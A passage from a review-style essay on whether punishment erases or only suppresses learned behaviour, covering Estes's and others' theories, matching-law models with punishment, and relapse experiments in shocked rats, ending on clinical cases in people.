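| Food continues, presses bring shock | It still pays, but it is dangerous |
| Food stops, no shock | It no longer pays |
| Food stops, presses bring shock | It no longer pays, and it is dangerous |

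Estes compared extinction with and without shock, as did Boe and Church, so their results show the effect of adding shock to extinction. Comparing punishment with extinction directly requires one group of rats that is shocked while food continues and another that loses the food without being shocked.

These rats would need the same amount of training, because Solomon reported that overtraining a response often makes it quicker to extinguish and easier to suppress with punishment. They should also be equally hungry, which might mean feeding some of them more outside the sessions. The experimenter would have to adjust the shock so that both groups slowed down equally over the same number of sessions. Even then, the rats in extinction would probably have made more presses by that point, since extinction works more slowly.

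The test afterward must also be the same for both groups. One reasonable choice is to turn off both the shock and the feeder for everyone. This puts the punished rats at a disadvantage, because they have never pressed with the feeder off and have yet to go through any extinction. The other is to turn off the shock and restore the food for everyone. Each rat's first pellet will then start to retrain it, so the most useful measure is how soon and how often it presses before that pellet arrives. On a variable-interval schedule, a pellet could already be due at the first press and end this period immediately, so the experimenter should withhold the first pellet for a fixed number of presses.

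If the rats have a second lever that earns food, every group should have one, and it should deliver food equally often in each group. The experimenter should then test some rats from each group with the second lever still working and others with it disconnected. In Solomon's account, Whiting and Mowrer's rats were tested only with their alternative route to food still available.

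## By what mechanism does punishment reduce responding?

Even a fair comparison with extinction would show only how long punished rats stay away from the lever, not why. If shock weakens the habit itself, a rat that has stopped pressing may have nothing left to recover, but the habit could be intact if shock instead frightens the rat or gives it something else to do.

In 1967, Estes sorted theories of punishment into three kinds. In unlearning theories, punishment weakens the connection between a situation and a response. In new-learning theories, the animal learns to do something else instead. In suppression theories, fear holds the response back directly, whether or not the animal does anything else.

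### Weakening the response or replacing it

Thorndike's law of 1913 is the simplest unlearning theory. It implies that once the shocks stop, a weakened connection should stay weak until new rewards rebuild it. A punished rat's pressing should therefore not rise while the feeder is off, and with the feeder on, the rat should have to relearn at least part of the habit. Estes saw pressing rise with the feeder off in 1944 and thought this counted against the theory.

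Edwin Guthrie, a psychologist who thought that animals associate a situation with whatever they do in it, argued that punishment replaces the punished response with a different one. In a 1935 passage that Church quotes, he wrote that punishment works by "forcing the animal or the child to do something different." He gave the example of training a dog to jump through a hoop, where the effect of punishment depends on whether the trainer applies it to the dog's front or its rear. Similarly, if shock makes a rat jump back, the sight of the lever may come to make it jump back, which would prevent it from pressing.

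On Guthrie's account, punishment can even strengthen a response if the reaction to pain resembles it. The new reaction should persist after the shocks stop, until another replaces it. But Estes wrote that researchers had long had only "meagre success" in identifying the responses that were supposed to compete with the punished one. Dunham (1971), in *Punishment: Method and Theory*, recommended recording several of an animal's responses at once and reported that early results cast doubt on the traditional theories.

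O. Hobart Mowrer and James Dinsmoor explained the reduction in responding as avoidance learning. In Mowrer's 1947 version, after a few shocks for pressing a lever, a rat comes to fear what it sees and feels when it starts to press. Stopping ends these sensations and reduces the fear, so the rat learns to stop through negative reinforcement, although the experimenter arranged only punishment. Dinsmoor's version was similar but referred to unpleasant cues instead of fear.

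If Mowrer was right, suppression could last a long time, because a rat that always stops partway never finds out that a full press is safe. But if the fear fades, stopping no longer brings relief, and the rat should start pressing again.

Estes doubted that rats learn avoidance quickly enough, and he also pointed out that punishing a response learned to avoid shock often fails to suppress it and sometimes makes it more frequent. He accepted that punished animals may eventually learn to avoid the lever. But he thought that suppression usually came first, and that avoidance mainly delayed recovery by keeping the animal away from the cues it feared.

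These explanations can all be partly true, so evidence for one is not always evidence against another. Church noted that no major theorist relied on only one, and that even Dinsmoor, who tried to explain as much as possible by avoidance, had to borrow from the others.

### Why would fear stop a hungry rat from pressing?

If fear suppresses pressing, as Estes proposed in 1944, pressing should return as the fear fades. But Estes later admitted that no one, himself included, had explained in detail why fear stops an animal from working for food. Researchers often said that the animal "freezes," which describes the behavior without explaining it.

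Estes himself had assumed, though he never published the idea, that fear works like a distraction. On this view, a frightened rat presses less because it did not learn to press with a pounding heart and tense muscles. Estes gave up this idea partly because a strange noise disrupts behavior most the first time, before the animal gets used to it, whereas the effect of punishment usually grows with repetition.

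Estes also cited other researchers' finding that the effect of fear depends on why the animal is responding. A signal that has preceded shock makes a rat press less for food, but it can make a rat respond faster if the response prevents shock. Distraction or freezing should disrupt both responses, so he suggested that the rat presses less for food because fear reduces its motivation for food.

### Estes's competition of motives

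Estes built his 1967 theory on this idea. He proposed that a response needs both a cue that the animal associates with it, such as the sight of the lever, and a simultaneous boost from a motive, such as hunger. A well-fed rat still associates the lever with pressing, but the cue rarely gets enough of a boost to produce a press.

Pain has its own motive system, which boosts flight and attack and inhibits hunger. After a few shocks, the cues that precede a lever press activate the pain system before any shock arrives. Hunger then boosts pressing less, so the rat presses less. Estes called this a competition of motives rather than responses, since the rat does not need to do anything in particular instead of pressing. The rat's association between the lever and pressing remains.

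For an experiment with separate trials, Estes put the prediction in a simple form:

chance of a punished response = chance of an unpunished response × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is how strongly the animal expects shock, from 0 to 1. In an invented example, two rats run down an alley after the food has stopped, and one has also received shocks.

| Stage of extinction | Unpunished rat's chance of running | Punished rat's expectation of shock | Punished rat's chance of running |
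|---|---|---|---|
| Last trial with shock | 60% | 0.75 | 15% |
| Some trials later | 40% | 0.25 | 30% |
| Later still | 25% | 0 | 25% |

The punished rat's running rises as its expectation of shock fades, then falls as it learns that the food is gone. It is always a fraction of the unpunished rat's running, so it never exceeds it. Estes assumed that each trial lasts until the rat runs, so both rats have the same number of chances to learn that running no longer brings food.

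A frightened rat that can press a lever at any time may hardly press it for hours, so during that time it doesn't learn that the shock is off or that the food is gone. When its fear fades, it may expect food more strongly than a rat that has been pressing without reward, and so it can press more than that rat does. Estes got this result from a computer simulation of groups of 100 imaginary animals. The result explains why compensatory recovery might occur in a lever box but not in an alley.

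When the simulated punishment was intense, recovery could come so late that the overshoot never appeared. An experimenter watching a rat behave this way would see no pressing and might conclude that the habit was gone, even though the theory assumes that shock leaves it in place.

One way to test the theory is to make the rat hungrier. This should increase the boost and bring back some pressing, unless the expectation of shock is strong enough to outweigh even severe hunger. Greater hunger did bring back some pressing in one of the rats that Storms, Boroczi and Broen tested. Estes conceded that he had only sketched the theory and that some of its predictions would need further mathematical work or simulation.

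### Defining punishment by its effect

In 1966, a year before Estes's revision, Azrin and Holz defined punishment as a reduction in the future probability of a response that results from what immediately follows the response. Their definition matched the one psychologists already used for reinforcement, except that reinforcement increases the probability.

Church explained in 1963 that psychologists had avoided such a definition because the effects of punishment seemed too variable. Most theorists preferred to call a stimulus noxious if an animal would learn to escape it, but few experimenters checked whether their animals would. Azrin's shocks to pigeons were too brief for a bird to learn to turn them off, yet strong ones reduced pecking.

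Defining punishment by its effect avoids that problem and requires no claim about fear or pain, so the definition cannot settle the dispute over mechanism. A shock that reduced responding would count as punishment whether it weakened a habit, frightened the animal or made it jump backward. The term "future probability" also does not specify how long the reduction must last.

### Shock as a signal that there is no food

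Azrin and Holz suggested that shock had signaled the absence of food to Estes's rats. This is plausible because Estes's shocks began when the food stopped. If the signal was all that kept the rats from pressing, pressing should return as soon as the shocks end. The rats would have kept their habit throughout, and the shock would not have needed to hurt to reduce their pressing.

In *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, Shahan and colleagues tested this by varying whether rats first received the shock while pressing still earned food. Food was available only in the first of four phases.

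| Group | Phase 1, food | Phase 2, no food | Phase 3, no food | Phase 4, no food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |
| B | Shock | No shock | Shock | No shock |
| C | No shock | Shock | No shock | No shock |

Group C followed Estes's order, so its rats received shock only when there was no food. Group B received shock along with food in the first phase and neither in the second. The return of shock in the third phase should have made Group B's rats press more if they treated it only as a signal, and less if they disliked it.

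Shahan and colleagues found some evidence of signaling in Group C. All the other changes in pressing seemed to come from the start or end of something unpleasant. Azrin and Holz may therefore have been partly right that Estes's rats recovered because a signal for no food disappeared. But signaling did not explain the results when rats had received shock and food together, as they do in most punishment experiments.

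The researchers also questioned the inference that many psychologists had drawn from Estes's result, that punishment must differ in kind from reward because its effects are temporary. They argued that this inference wrongly assumes that reward directly strengthens a response. Estes had come to a similar view by 1967. He wrote that he had been right to expect symmetry between reward and punishment, but had looked for the wrong kind. In his revised theory, both change how much motivation supports an association, rather than directly strengthening or weakening the association itself.

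### Does punishment subtract from one option or add to the others?

Other researchers approached the mechanism through choice. They gave animals two levers or keys that both earned food, added shocks, and measured how the animals divided their responses. Klapes (2020), in *Predicting and Testing a Contemporary Quantitative Model of Punishment*, reviews this work, which began with a rule that Richard Herrnstein discovered in 1961. Herrnstein's pigeons matched their pecks to their food. A key that supplied 75 percent of the food received about 75 percent of the pecks. If B₁ and B₂ are responses on the two options and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards obtained from them, the *matching law* is

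B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

To include punishment, Peter de Villiers proposed in 1977 that punishers subtract from the value of the option that produces them. Farley and Fantino (1978) added an exchange rate, *c*, for how many rewards one punisher cancels, because a shock and a few seconds of grain have no common unit. With P₁ and P₂ as the punishers from each option, the subtractive model is

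B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = (R₁ − cP₁) / [(R₁ − cP₁) + (R₂ − cP₂)].

Deluty had proposed an alternative in 1976. In that model, punishing one option adds to the value of the other, much as a new-learning theorist would expect if the animal goes to the other option to avoid shock. With the exchange rate that Farley later included, the additive model is

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = (R₁ + cP₂) / [(R₁ + cP₂) + (R₂ + cP₁)].

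Deluty had based the additive model on three rats. Each of two levers earned food about 40 times an hour. The first lever also brought about 10 shocks an hour, while the shock rate on the second rose from zero to about 20 an hour. As that rate rose, the rats pressed the first lever more. But both models predict this. With *c* set at 1, the subtractive model predicts that the first lever's share of presses will rise from 43 to 60 percent, and the additive model predicts a rise from 44 to 55 percent.

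The models make different predictions when two options are punished equally but one produces more rewards. In a hypothetical case, a pigeon gets 60 rewards an hour from one key and 20 from the other, along with 10 shocks an hour from each, and one shock cancels one reward.

| | Value of richer key | Value of poorer key | Share of pecks on richer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 60 | 20 | 75% |
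| Shock subtracts | 60 − 10 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 83% |
| Shock adds to the other key | 60 + 10 = 70 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 70% |

Subtracting 10 units removes half of the poorer key's value but only a sixth of the richer key's, so the pigeon should shift toward the richer key. In the additive model, adding 10 units raises the poorer key's value by a larger proportion, so the pigeon should shift toward the poorer key.

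De Villiers ran this test in 1980. In the first experiment, three pigeons pecked two keys, one reinforced about once a minute and the other about once every three minutes, with equal shocks on both. Two birds shifted toward the richer key at every shock intensity, and more so as the intensity rose. The third shifted the other way in its first shock condition but toward the richer key in the rest. In a second experiment with three new birds, one shifted toward the richer key in every condition, and the other two did so in two out of three conditions. The exceptions are a reason for caution because there were so few birds, but most of the results favored subtraction.

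Farley (1980) repeated the test with three pigeons and also found a shift toward the richer key. He then tested a less intuitive prediction of the additive model, that adding shocks should make a bird peck more in total, because shock raises the combined value of the two keys in the table from 80 to 100. All six birds pecked less in total in every shock condition than without shock. This is good evidence against the additive model, at least for pigeons and shock.

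Lie and Alsop counted only these two 1980 publications as direct comparisons of the models in animals. Farley and Fantino's 1978 work supplied the exchange rate but did not compare the models' predictions.

In a 1978 experiment, four people pressed a lever to earn pennies and sometimes lost one for pressing. Bradshaw and colleagues fitted a version of the matching law for a single response and found that punishment left the estimated maximum response rate unchanged but raised the estimated value of doing something else. This seemed to favor addition, but subtraction could produce a similar result. If punishment cancels part of each participant's earnings, the participant needs more pennies to reach half the maximum rate. In an equation with no term for punishment, that could appear as a higher value for the alternative.

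In 2003 Critchfield and colleagues had students click a mouse to gain or lose eight cents at a time. When losses were equal, the students generally shifted toward the better-paying option, as the subtractive equation predicts. In the most detailed comparison, that equation fitted better for 11 of 13 people.

Riley, Klapes and McDowell (2018), in *Toward a contemporary quantitative model of punishment*, used the same data to compare the subtractive equation with simpler ones, deducting points for each extra adjustable parameter. The subtractive equation was only 7.5 points ahead of a flexible matching law that ignored punishment, and researchers usually want a lead of at least 10. By that standard, the comparison could not rule out the equation without punishment, so the punishment terms may be unnecessary.

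Klapes then developed five new models. One extended a version of the matching law designed for several influences on choice, and it outperformed the equation that omits punishment in an experiment with people. In *A contemporary quantitative model for continuous choice under reinforcing and punishing contingencies*, Klapes and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 30 data sets and found that a model of this kind fitted human choices much better than the additive or subtractive model. De Villiers's and Farley's results are still evidence against the additive model, but the simple subtractive model may not be the right alternative.

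Researchers often call the subtractive model "direct suppression," but the model does not imply that punishment damages the response. When P₁ and P₂ are zero, both the subtractive and additive formulas become Herrnstein's original law, so both predict that an animal will return to its old preference once it has adjusted to the end of punishment. Neither formula includes a term for how long or how severely the experimenter punished the animal, so neither can represent a permanent effect.

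### Fear of shock and knowledge of what causes it

An animal can fear a shock without realizing that its own behavior causes it. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) measured fear and punishment separately in 48 rats that pressed two levers for food. About once a minute, a press on one lever also turned on a ten-second cue, either a tone or a flashing light, that ended in shock. The other lever produced a harmless cue. The study measured fear by how much less a rat pressed during the shock cue, and punishment by how much it avoided the dangerous lever when no cue was on.

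A statistical procedure that grouped similar rats separated 15 that avoided the dangerous lever from 33 that mostly did not. The 33 pressed both levers somewhat less, as rats do when shocks come regardless of their behavior. Yet they feared the shock cue about as much as the 15 did. They also did not seem more interested in food, since the two groups had pressed at similar rates before any shocks.

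The researchers concluded that the 33 rats had failed to connect their presses with the shock, but raised the possibility that the rats had connected them and could not act on it. Either way, general fear of shock was not enough to make the rats avoid the lever that caused it.

The procedure probably made the connection between pressing and shock unusually hard to learn. Most presses were safe, and a cue always came between a dangerous press and its shock. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues noted in an earlier review that such a cue can slow punishment learning because it predicts the shock better than the press does. If the connection were more obvious, far fewer than two-thirds of rats might miss it. Estes could also have replied that these rats kept pressing despite their fear because they feared the cue instead of the lever.

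Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, gave each of eight mice matched shocks on two levers. The mice had access to each lever in turn for five minutes, and both levers earned food. On one lever, every eighth press brought a 0.3-milliampere shock. The experimenters then replayed those shocks at the same times while the mouse had access to the other lever, regardless of what the mouse did. Over three days, the mice pressed the shock-causing lever less and less, but they did not reduce their pressing on the other.

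This design compares each mouse with itself, so differences in sensitivity between animals cannot bias the result, as Church found they could in experiments with paired animals. Fear of the lever's appearance is also an unlikely explanation, since shocks occurred in the presence of both levers. The design does not exclude Mowrer's idea that the animal fears the sensation of starting to press, because shock regularly followed that sensation only on the punished lever. The shock was also mild, and a stronger one might have frightened the mice away from both levers.

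### What happens in the brain during the first shocks?

*Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rats' first experiences of punishment matter most for learning to avoid it. The study examined the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with neurons that release dopamine. According to a common theory, these neurons become more active when an outcome is better than expected and less active when it is worse, and the animal learns from this drop in activity not to repeat what it has just done.

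Before the first two punishment sessions, the researchers injected this region in six rats with a drug that blocks GABA, a chemical that quiets neurons. Seven others received salt water. The drugged rats pressed the punished lever more than the others did, and continued to do so in later sessions without the drug, although every tenth press still brought a shock. Both groups pressed the unpunished lever about equally. In rats that had already learned to avoid the punished lever, the drug did not increase pressing on that lever while punishment continued.

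In another ten rats, they stimulated the dopamine neurons directly. Stimulation during early punishment made five of the rats press both levers less at the time, but afterward those rats pressed the punished lever more than the other five did. Together, the two experiments suggest that inhibition of dopamine neurons during the first shocks helps produce lasting avoidance.

Recordings from other rats only partly support this account. GABA release onto the dopamine neurons rose sharply during the first shocks, as the theory predicts, but the neurons as a group became more active during shock. Tan and colleagues suggested that different dopamine neurons may respond differently. They also found that the rats given the drug early were later more active in an open space, so the drug may have affected more than what the rats learned about the lever.

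The experiments examine how a rat learns avoidance but do not show what happens to its earlier knowledge that pressing brings food. The results fit best with theories in which punishment adds new learning, because interfering with the first shocks had a lasting effect on avoidance but little effect on rewarded pressing of the other lever. Direct weakening could still explain the results if the same dopamine signal weakens the punished response.

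### Which explanations allow elimination?

Elimination follows straightforwardly from punishment only if punishment weakens the habit directly. If each shock removes some of the habit's strength, enough shocks could remove all of it, and the rat would then have to learn to press as if for the first time. Mild punishment would leave part of the habit. The recovery that Skinner and Estes saw after brief punishment therefore does not rule out weakening by longer or stronger punishment, although the rise in pressing without food shows that something else was also suppressing their rats' pressing.

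Replacement could also eliminate a response if each cue can connect to only one response at a time, as Estes held before 1967. In that theory, once the sight of the lever makes a rat jump back, that sight is no longer connected with pressing. But this would happen only to cues that were present during punishment. A cue that the rat had met only in training would still lead to pressing, so the response could return in another place.

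The habit survives if a cue can keep its old connection alongside the new one. Marchant and colleagues take this view of both punishment and extinction, describing each as later learning that interferes with the expression of what the animal learned first. A punished rat has learned that pressing brings shock as well as food, and these two facts are compatible.

The explanations based on fear, avoidance, signaling and Estes's competition of motives also imply that the original learning remains. They can still explain why a rat never presses again, since it may never find out that the danger has passed. Its habit might eventually disappear through ordinary forgetting, but punishment would not have eliminated it. Extinction is unlikely to eliminate it either, because a rat that does not press cannot learn that pressing is no longer rewarded.

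To test whether long, severe punishment eliminates a habit or only suppresses it, an experimenter could punish rats this way and then put them back in the box without the lever, as Estes did after brief punishment. If the rats pressed again once the lever was back, the habit had survived. If they did not, the habit might be gone, or the rats might still fear pressing, because, as Estes pointed out, a rat cannot lose its fear of the feel of pressing while there is nothing to press.

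## Can a punished response be brought back?

Estes removed the lever so that his rats could lose their fear before he tested them. Other experimenters use relapse tests, in which they move the rat to a different place, give it a free reward, or take away the activity that replaced the punished response.

Miller and Kraeling (1952) and Murray and Berkun (1955) trained rats to run down an alley for food, then shocked them there. The rats stopped running in that alley but ran again in a similar one. The experimenters called this displacement, a term from psychoanalysis, as when a man who is afraid to shout at his boss shouts at his children instead.

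Neal Miller proposed that the tendencies to approach food and to avoid shock both carry over to similar places, but that avoidance weakens faster as the places become less alike. In an invented example, a rat runs whenever its tendency to approach is stronger than its tendency to avoid.

| Alley | Approach | Avoidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rat received shocks | 60 | 80 | −20 |
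| Similar alley | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Less similar alley | 40 | 20 | +20 |

The rat's running in the second alley suggests that the shocks did not erase the habit. But a hungry rat may explore any new alley, so these experiments need untrained rats for comparison. Lever pressing is a better test because untrained rats rarely press levers.

### Changing the box

In 2015, Bouton and Schepers trained female rats to press a lever for food in one box (Context A) and then punished pressing in another (Context B). Presses in B still earned food, but about once every 90 seconds a press also brought a brief shock. The rats soon pressed much less. In a later test without food or shock, they pressed more in A than in B, so the response had renewed.

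Bouton and Schepers tested whether rats simply come to fear Context B and feel safe again in A. They taught rats one response in A and punished it in B, and taught them a second response in B and punished it in A. The rats therefore received both food and shock in each box. At test, the first response returned only in A and the second only in B. Fear of a box would have suppressed both responses there, so the rats must have learned to withhold a particular response in a particular place.

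This result does not rule out a limited kind of erasure. Punishment might break only the connections between a response and the cues present at the time, as a replacement theory might suggest. A rat punished in B would then still connect pressing with the walls, floor and smell of A, and those connections would produce renewal in A.

Another of their experiments makes that less likely. Rats trained in A and punished in B also pressed more in a third, neutral box than in B. They had not learned to press in the third box, so its walls and smell had no connection with pressing. It shared mainly the lever with A, and the lever had also been present during punishment in B. If the shocks had broken the connection between lever and pressing, the rats should have pressed as little in the third box as in B, unless the third box reminded them of A.

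A 2022 experiment used the same punishment procedure with 32 male rats and added a comparison with extinction. The two boxes, A and B, differed in wall pattern, floor and smell. After six days of training in A, the rats spent four days in B under one of three conditions. Twelve earned food but received half-second, 0.5-milliampere shocks for some of their presses. Another twelve also earned food, and each received a shock whenever its partner in the punished group did. The other eight, the extinction group, received neither food nor shock.

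The partners slowed down at first, but by the fourth day they were pressing about as fast as they had at the end of training. This again suggests that general fear did not keep the punished rats from pressing, although the design has the flaw that Church found in all such pairings. In the final test, the punished and extinguished rats both pressed more in A than in B, by similar amounts. With so few rats, the test could have missed a modest difference between punishment and extinction.

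### New learning on top of old

Bouton and others explain these results by *interference*. They propose that what a rat learns about shock interferes with what it still knows about food, mostly in the place where it was shocked. What it learned about food carries over to other places more easily than what it learned about shock. Extinction works in much the same way, except that the rat learns that pressing no longer brings food.

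The passage of time can also count as a change of context. In a second experiment in 2022, rats spent a week in their home cages after punishment or extinction and then returned to the same box, where they received no food or shock. Both groups pressed more in the first minute than in the last minute before the break, an effect psychologists call *spontaneous recovery*. The two groups did not differ significantly, but the analysis included only 15 rats.

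The third experiment measured relearning, the most demanding of the four tests of elimination. When pressing produced food again, without shock, the rats that had undergone extinction relearned to press much faster than they had first learned. The seven punished rats took about as long as they had the first time. By this test alone, punishment had eliminated the habit but extinction had not.

Yet other rats given the same punishment had pressed again as soon as they changed boxes, so the habit had probably survived in the rats that relearned slowly as well. The experimenters had predicted the difference between the groups. A rat whose pressing was extinguished learned to stop when there was no food, so the return of food changes its context. A punished rat learned to stop while food was available, so the return of food leaves it in the context where it learned to stop.

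That explains why the punished rats would relearn more slowly than the extinguished ones, but not why they relearned at the same speed as beginners. They may have remembered how to press but been wary of doing it, so that the two effects roughly canceled out.

The same brain region can also affect relapse differently after punishment than after extinction. According to Marchant and colleagues, silencing the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in motivation, reduces relapse to alcohol seeking after either procedure. But silencing the basolateral amygdala, which helps animals learn about both rewards and dangers, makes rats seek cocaine more in the training box after punishment and less after extinction. A similar pattern of relapse therefore need not mean that the same process suppressed the response.

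### Rats that worked for drugs

Most relapse tests after punishment come from addiction research, where researchers ask why people return to a drug they gave up because of the harm it did. In 2003, Panlilio and others let rats press a lever for remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, and then punished pressing in three sessions with half-second shocks of 1.5 milliamperes. Later they gave the rats five free infusions at the start of a session, and more after one, two and three hours if the rats had not begun to press. The free infusions increased the rats' return to pressing for the drug.

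This is a form of reinstatement, but the rats' own presses also earned remifentanil during the test. Once a rat had pressed a few times, the drug could have retrained it. The result shows that the rats would resume pressing, but not how much of the habit remained when the test began. Each condition also had only four or five rats.

Marchant and others avoided retraining in a 2013 experiment with rats bred to prefer alcohol. The rats learned to press for alcohol in one box. In a second box, pressing still earned alcohol, but half of the rewarded presses also brought a half-second shock, which rose from 0.45 to as much as 1.09 milliamperes. In 30-minute tests without alcohol, both the punished rats and rats that had gone through extinction pressed more in the first box than in the second. Shocks given regardless of pressing did not reduce drinking in the second box, so fear of that box is again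 a poor explanation for why the punished rats stopped.

Krasnova and others (2014) tested whether a punished response would return with time. Rats pressed a lever for methamphetamine or food, and then, over nine or ten sessions, half of the rewarded presses also brought a shock. The rats then stayed in their home cages, and both groups pressed more when tested after 21 days than after two. Some of that increase may have been unrelated to punishment, because drug seeking can also grow during abstinence in rats that have never been punished.

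An experiment with alcohol by Campbell and others (2019) helps separate these explanations. Rats tested about a month after punishment pressed more in the punishment box than rats tested after one day, but not in the training box. If the rats had only come to want alcohol more, pressing should have increased in both boxes, unless it was already near its maximum in the training box. Because pressing increased only where the rats had been shocked, the result suggests that whatever was suppressing it there had weakened with time.

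### Taking away the alternative

A punished rat that has found another way to get food may stay away from the old lever only as long as the alternative works. In 1973, Rawson and Leitenberg trained rats to press a lever for food, then gave them food for pressing a second lever. Pressing the first lever now brought a half-second, 0.25-milliampere shock and no food. When the second lever also stopped producing food, the rats went back to the first. Over 15 sessions, they pressed it about as much as rats that had never been shocked.

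Stronger shock gave a different result. Kestner (2011), in *The Effects of Punishment on Resurgence in Laboratory Rats*, concluded that adding punishment can reduce resurgence and sometimes eliminate it. A 2015 article by Kestner and others with the same title reported an experiment similar in design to Rawson and Leitenberg's, with a 0.6-milliampere shock and a nose poke as the alternative way to earn food. Only one of the five punished rats pressed more after nose poking stopped producing food, compared with four of the five unpunished rats. If punishment had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about one time in five.

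Okouchi (2015), in *Resurgence of Two-Response Sequences Punished by Point-Loss Response Cost in Humans*, tried a milder punisher with 24 students. Eight white squares appeared on a touch screen, and 12 of the students learned to earn points by touching two particular squares in order. That sequence then stopped earning points, while a different sequence earned many. Half of the students also lost 100 points, worth about four US cents, each time they used the old sequence. By the end of this phase, only one of the 12 still used the old sequence at all.

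When the new sequence stopped earning points, the other 11 students used the old one again. This alone would prove little, because students who had never earned points for their assigned target sequence also began to produce it. Of the 12 such students in Okouchi's experiment, ten had not produced it at the end of the previous phase, and all ten now did, presumably because people try other things when their usual method stops working. But the students who had once earned points for their sequence used it significantly more often. Among them, those who had also lost points for it used it about as often as those who had not.

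Okouchi needed the untrained students to distinguish the return of an old habit from random searching. Neither rat experiment had such a comparison group. The students' losses were small, though, and some lost points only once, so the result is weak evidence about strong punishment.

Kestner and others suggested that the weaker shock or the longer test might explain why Rawson and Leitenberg saw resurgence. Okouchi thought test length was an unlikely explanation, since the students returned to their old sequence in even shorter tests. Shock strength remains plausible, but the rat experiments also differed in other ways, including whether the alternative response was pressing another lever or a nose poke.

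### How severe was the punishment?

The most serious objection to using relapse tests as evidence that a punished response survives is that the experimenters may have punished it too mildly. The table lists the shocks used in the relapse experiments with rats, with a range where the experimenters raised the current over several sessions.

| Experiment | Relapse test | Current (mA) | Duration (s) | Did the response return? |
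|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawson and Leitenberg, 1973 | Alternative stops paying | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Kestner and others, 2015 | Alternative stops paying | 0.6 | 0.5 | In one of five rats |
| 2022 comparison with extinction | Change of box | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Panlilio and others, 2003 | Free drug, with more available | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Marchant and others, 2013 | Change of box | 0.45 to 1.09 | 0.5 | Yes |
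| Krasnova and others, 2014 | Time away | 0.12 to 0.66 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Campbell and others, 2019 | Change of box and time away | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes |

These currents overlap with those that produced lasting suppression in earlier experiments. Some of Storms and Boroczi's rats had still not resumed pressing two weeks after shocks of 0.6 milliamperes. Figueira's rats hardly recovered in the hours after shocks of 1.0 milliampere, and Boe and Church's strongest shock was about 1.47 milliamperes. Panlilio's shock, at 1.5 milliamperes, was as strong as any of these. It also delivered more charge than the longest of Storms and Boroczi's shocks, roughly 0.75 millicoulombs (1.5 milliamperes × 0.5 seconds) compared with 0.6 (0.6 milliamperes × 1 second).

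So a weaker current cannot be the whole reason that punished responses return in relapse tests. But the severity of punishment depends on more than current and duration. In most of the drug experiments, only about half of the rewarded presses brought shock, and the experimenters began with weak shocks and increased them. Increasing the shock this way had made the full shock much less effective in Miller's rats.

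The procedure in *Reduced alcohol‐seeking in male offspring of sires exposed to alcohol self‐administration* is typical. The shock current rose by 0.2 milliamperes a session to 0.6, and then to 0.7 only for rats that were still pressing more than 25 times after three sessions. This is a sensible way to find a shock that stops each rat without hurting it more than necessary, but a poor test of whether the harshest punishment can eliminate a habit.

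The experiments on severe punishment have the opposite weakness. Storms, Boroczi and Broen waited two weeks and then made their rats hungrier, and Boe and Church watched theirs for nine hours without food, but neither study put the rats in a different training box or gave them free pellets. Panlilio's experiment comes closest to testing relapse after severe punishment, because it combined a strong, sudden shock with a free reward, but it had only three sessions of punishment and its test allowed relearning. None of these experiments tested for relapse after shocks near the top of Solomon's range, around 4 milliamperes.

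It is a reasonable extrapolation that the habit would survive those shocks too, since it survived shocks of 1.09 milliamperes in Marchant's rats. But this assumes that stronger punishment has the same kind of effect, only larger. Skinner made a similar assumption when he reasoned from a slap to severe punishment.

### When the response does not return

If someone did run a renewal test after very severe punishment and the rats pressed in neither box, that would not prove that the punishment had erased the response. In the invented example of the three alleys, avoidance was 80 in the first alley and halved with each step to a less similar one. With a much stronger shock, it might be 200, 100 and 50. Approach would still be 60, 50 and 40, so the rat would now refuse to run in any of the alleys, even though its habit was as strong as before.

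An animal may fail to relapse for reasons even less related to punishment. In *Reduced alcohol‐seeking*, rats whose fathers had worked for alcohol relapsed less in the training box than rats whose fathers had not, although the experimenters had punished both groups in the same way. In another 2019 experiment by Campbell and others, rats relapsed less if they had spent the month after punishment in a more stimulating cage. The fathers' drinking and the cage probably did not change how the shocks had affected the original learning.

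To test whether punishment has erased a response or fear is still suppressing it, an experimenter needs to reduce the fear without letting the rat relearn the response. Drugs can do this faster than Estes's long sessions without a lever. In 2005, Panlilio and others punished rats for taking remifentanil, an opioid, until the rats had gone an hour without pressing. When they then turned off the shock and injected lorazepam, a sedative that reduces anxiety, the rats began pressing for remifentanil again. The rats had received no free opioid to remind them of the reward, so lorazepam probably worked by weakening whatever was suppressing the response. However, remifentanil was available during the test, so relearning may have contributed once the rats had started pressing.

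In 2018, Pelloux and others increased punished pressing in the same box where rats had been shocked. The rats first learned to press for cocaine in one box, and the experimenters then punished pressing in another with shocks that rose to 0.5 or 0.7 milliamperes. Before a test with no cocaine, they injected drugs that temporarily silenced either the basolateral amygdala or the neighboring central amygdala. Silencing either region made the rats press more in the box where they had been punished. The same injections did not increase pressing when it had been reduced by extinction instead of punishment, so the drugs had not just made the animals more active.

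These rats resumed pressing when injections temporarily disrupted part of the brain, even though they were in the box where they had been punished and received no free cocaine and no reward for pressing. The cocaine habit must have survived punishment in some form. Had the rats still not pressed, the habit might have been gone, or another part of the brain might have kept them away from the lever. A failure to press would be just as ambiguous after severe punishment, but a return of pressing under these injections would be clear evidence that even severe punishment had left the habit in place.

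## How long has suppression lasted in people?

Most of the evidence on people comes from treating children and adults with severe intellectual disabilities or autism for dangerous behavior, such as hitting their own heads or putting choking hazards in their mouths. The clinicians wanted to stop the injuries and had little reason to test whether the behavior could come back, since a relapse could hurt the person.

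These cases also differ from the animal experiments because nobody trained the behavior. An experimenter knows that food keeps a rat pressing, and can disconnect the feeder. A child may hit himself to get attention, to end an unwanted lesson, or for the sensation. If the clinician doesn't know which, the reward may continue during and after treatment.

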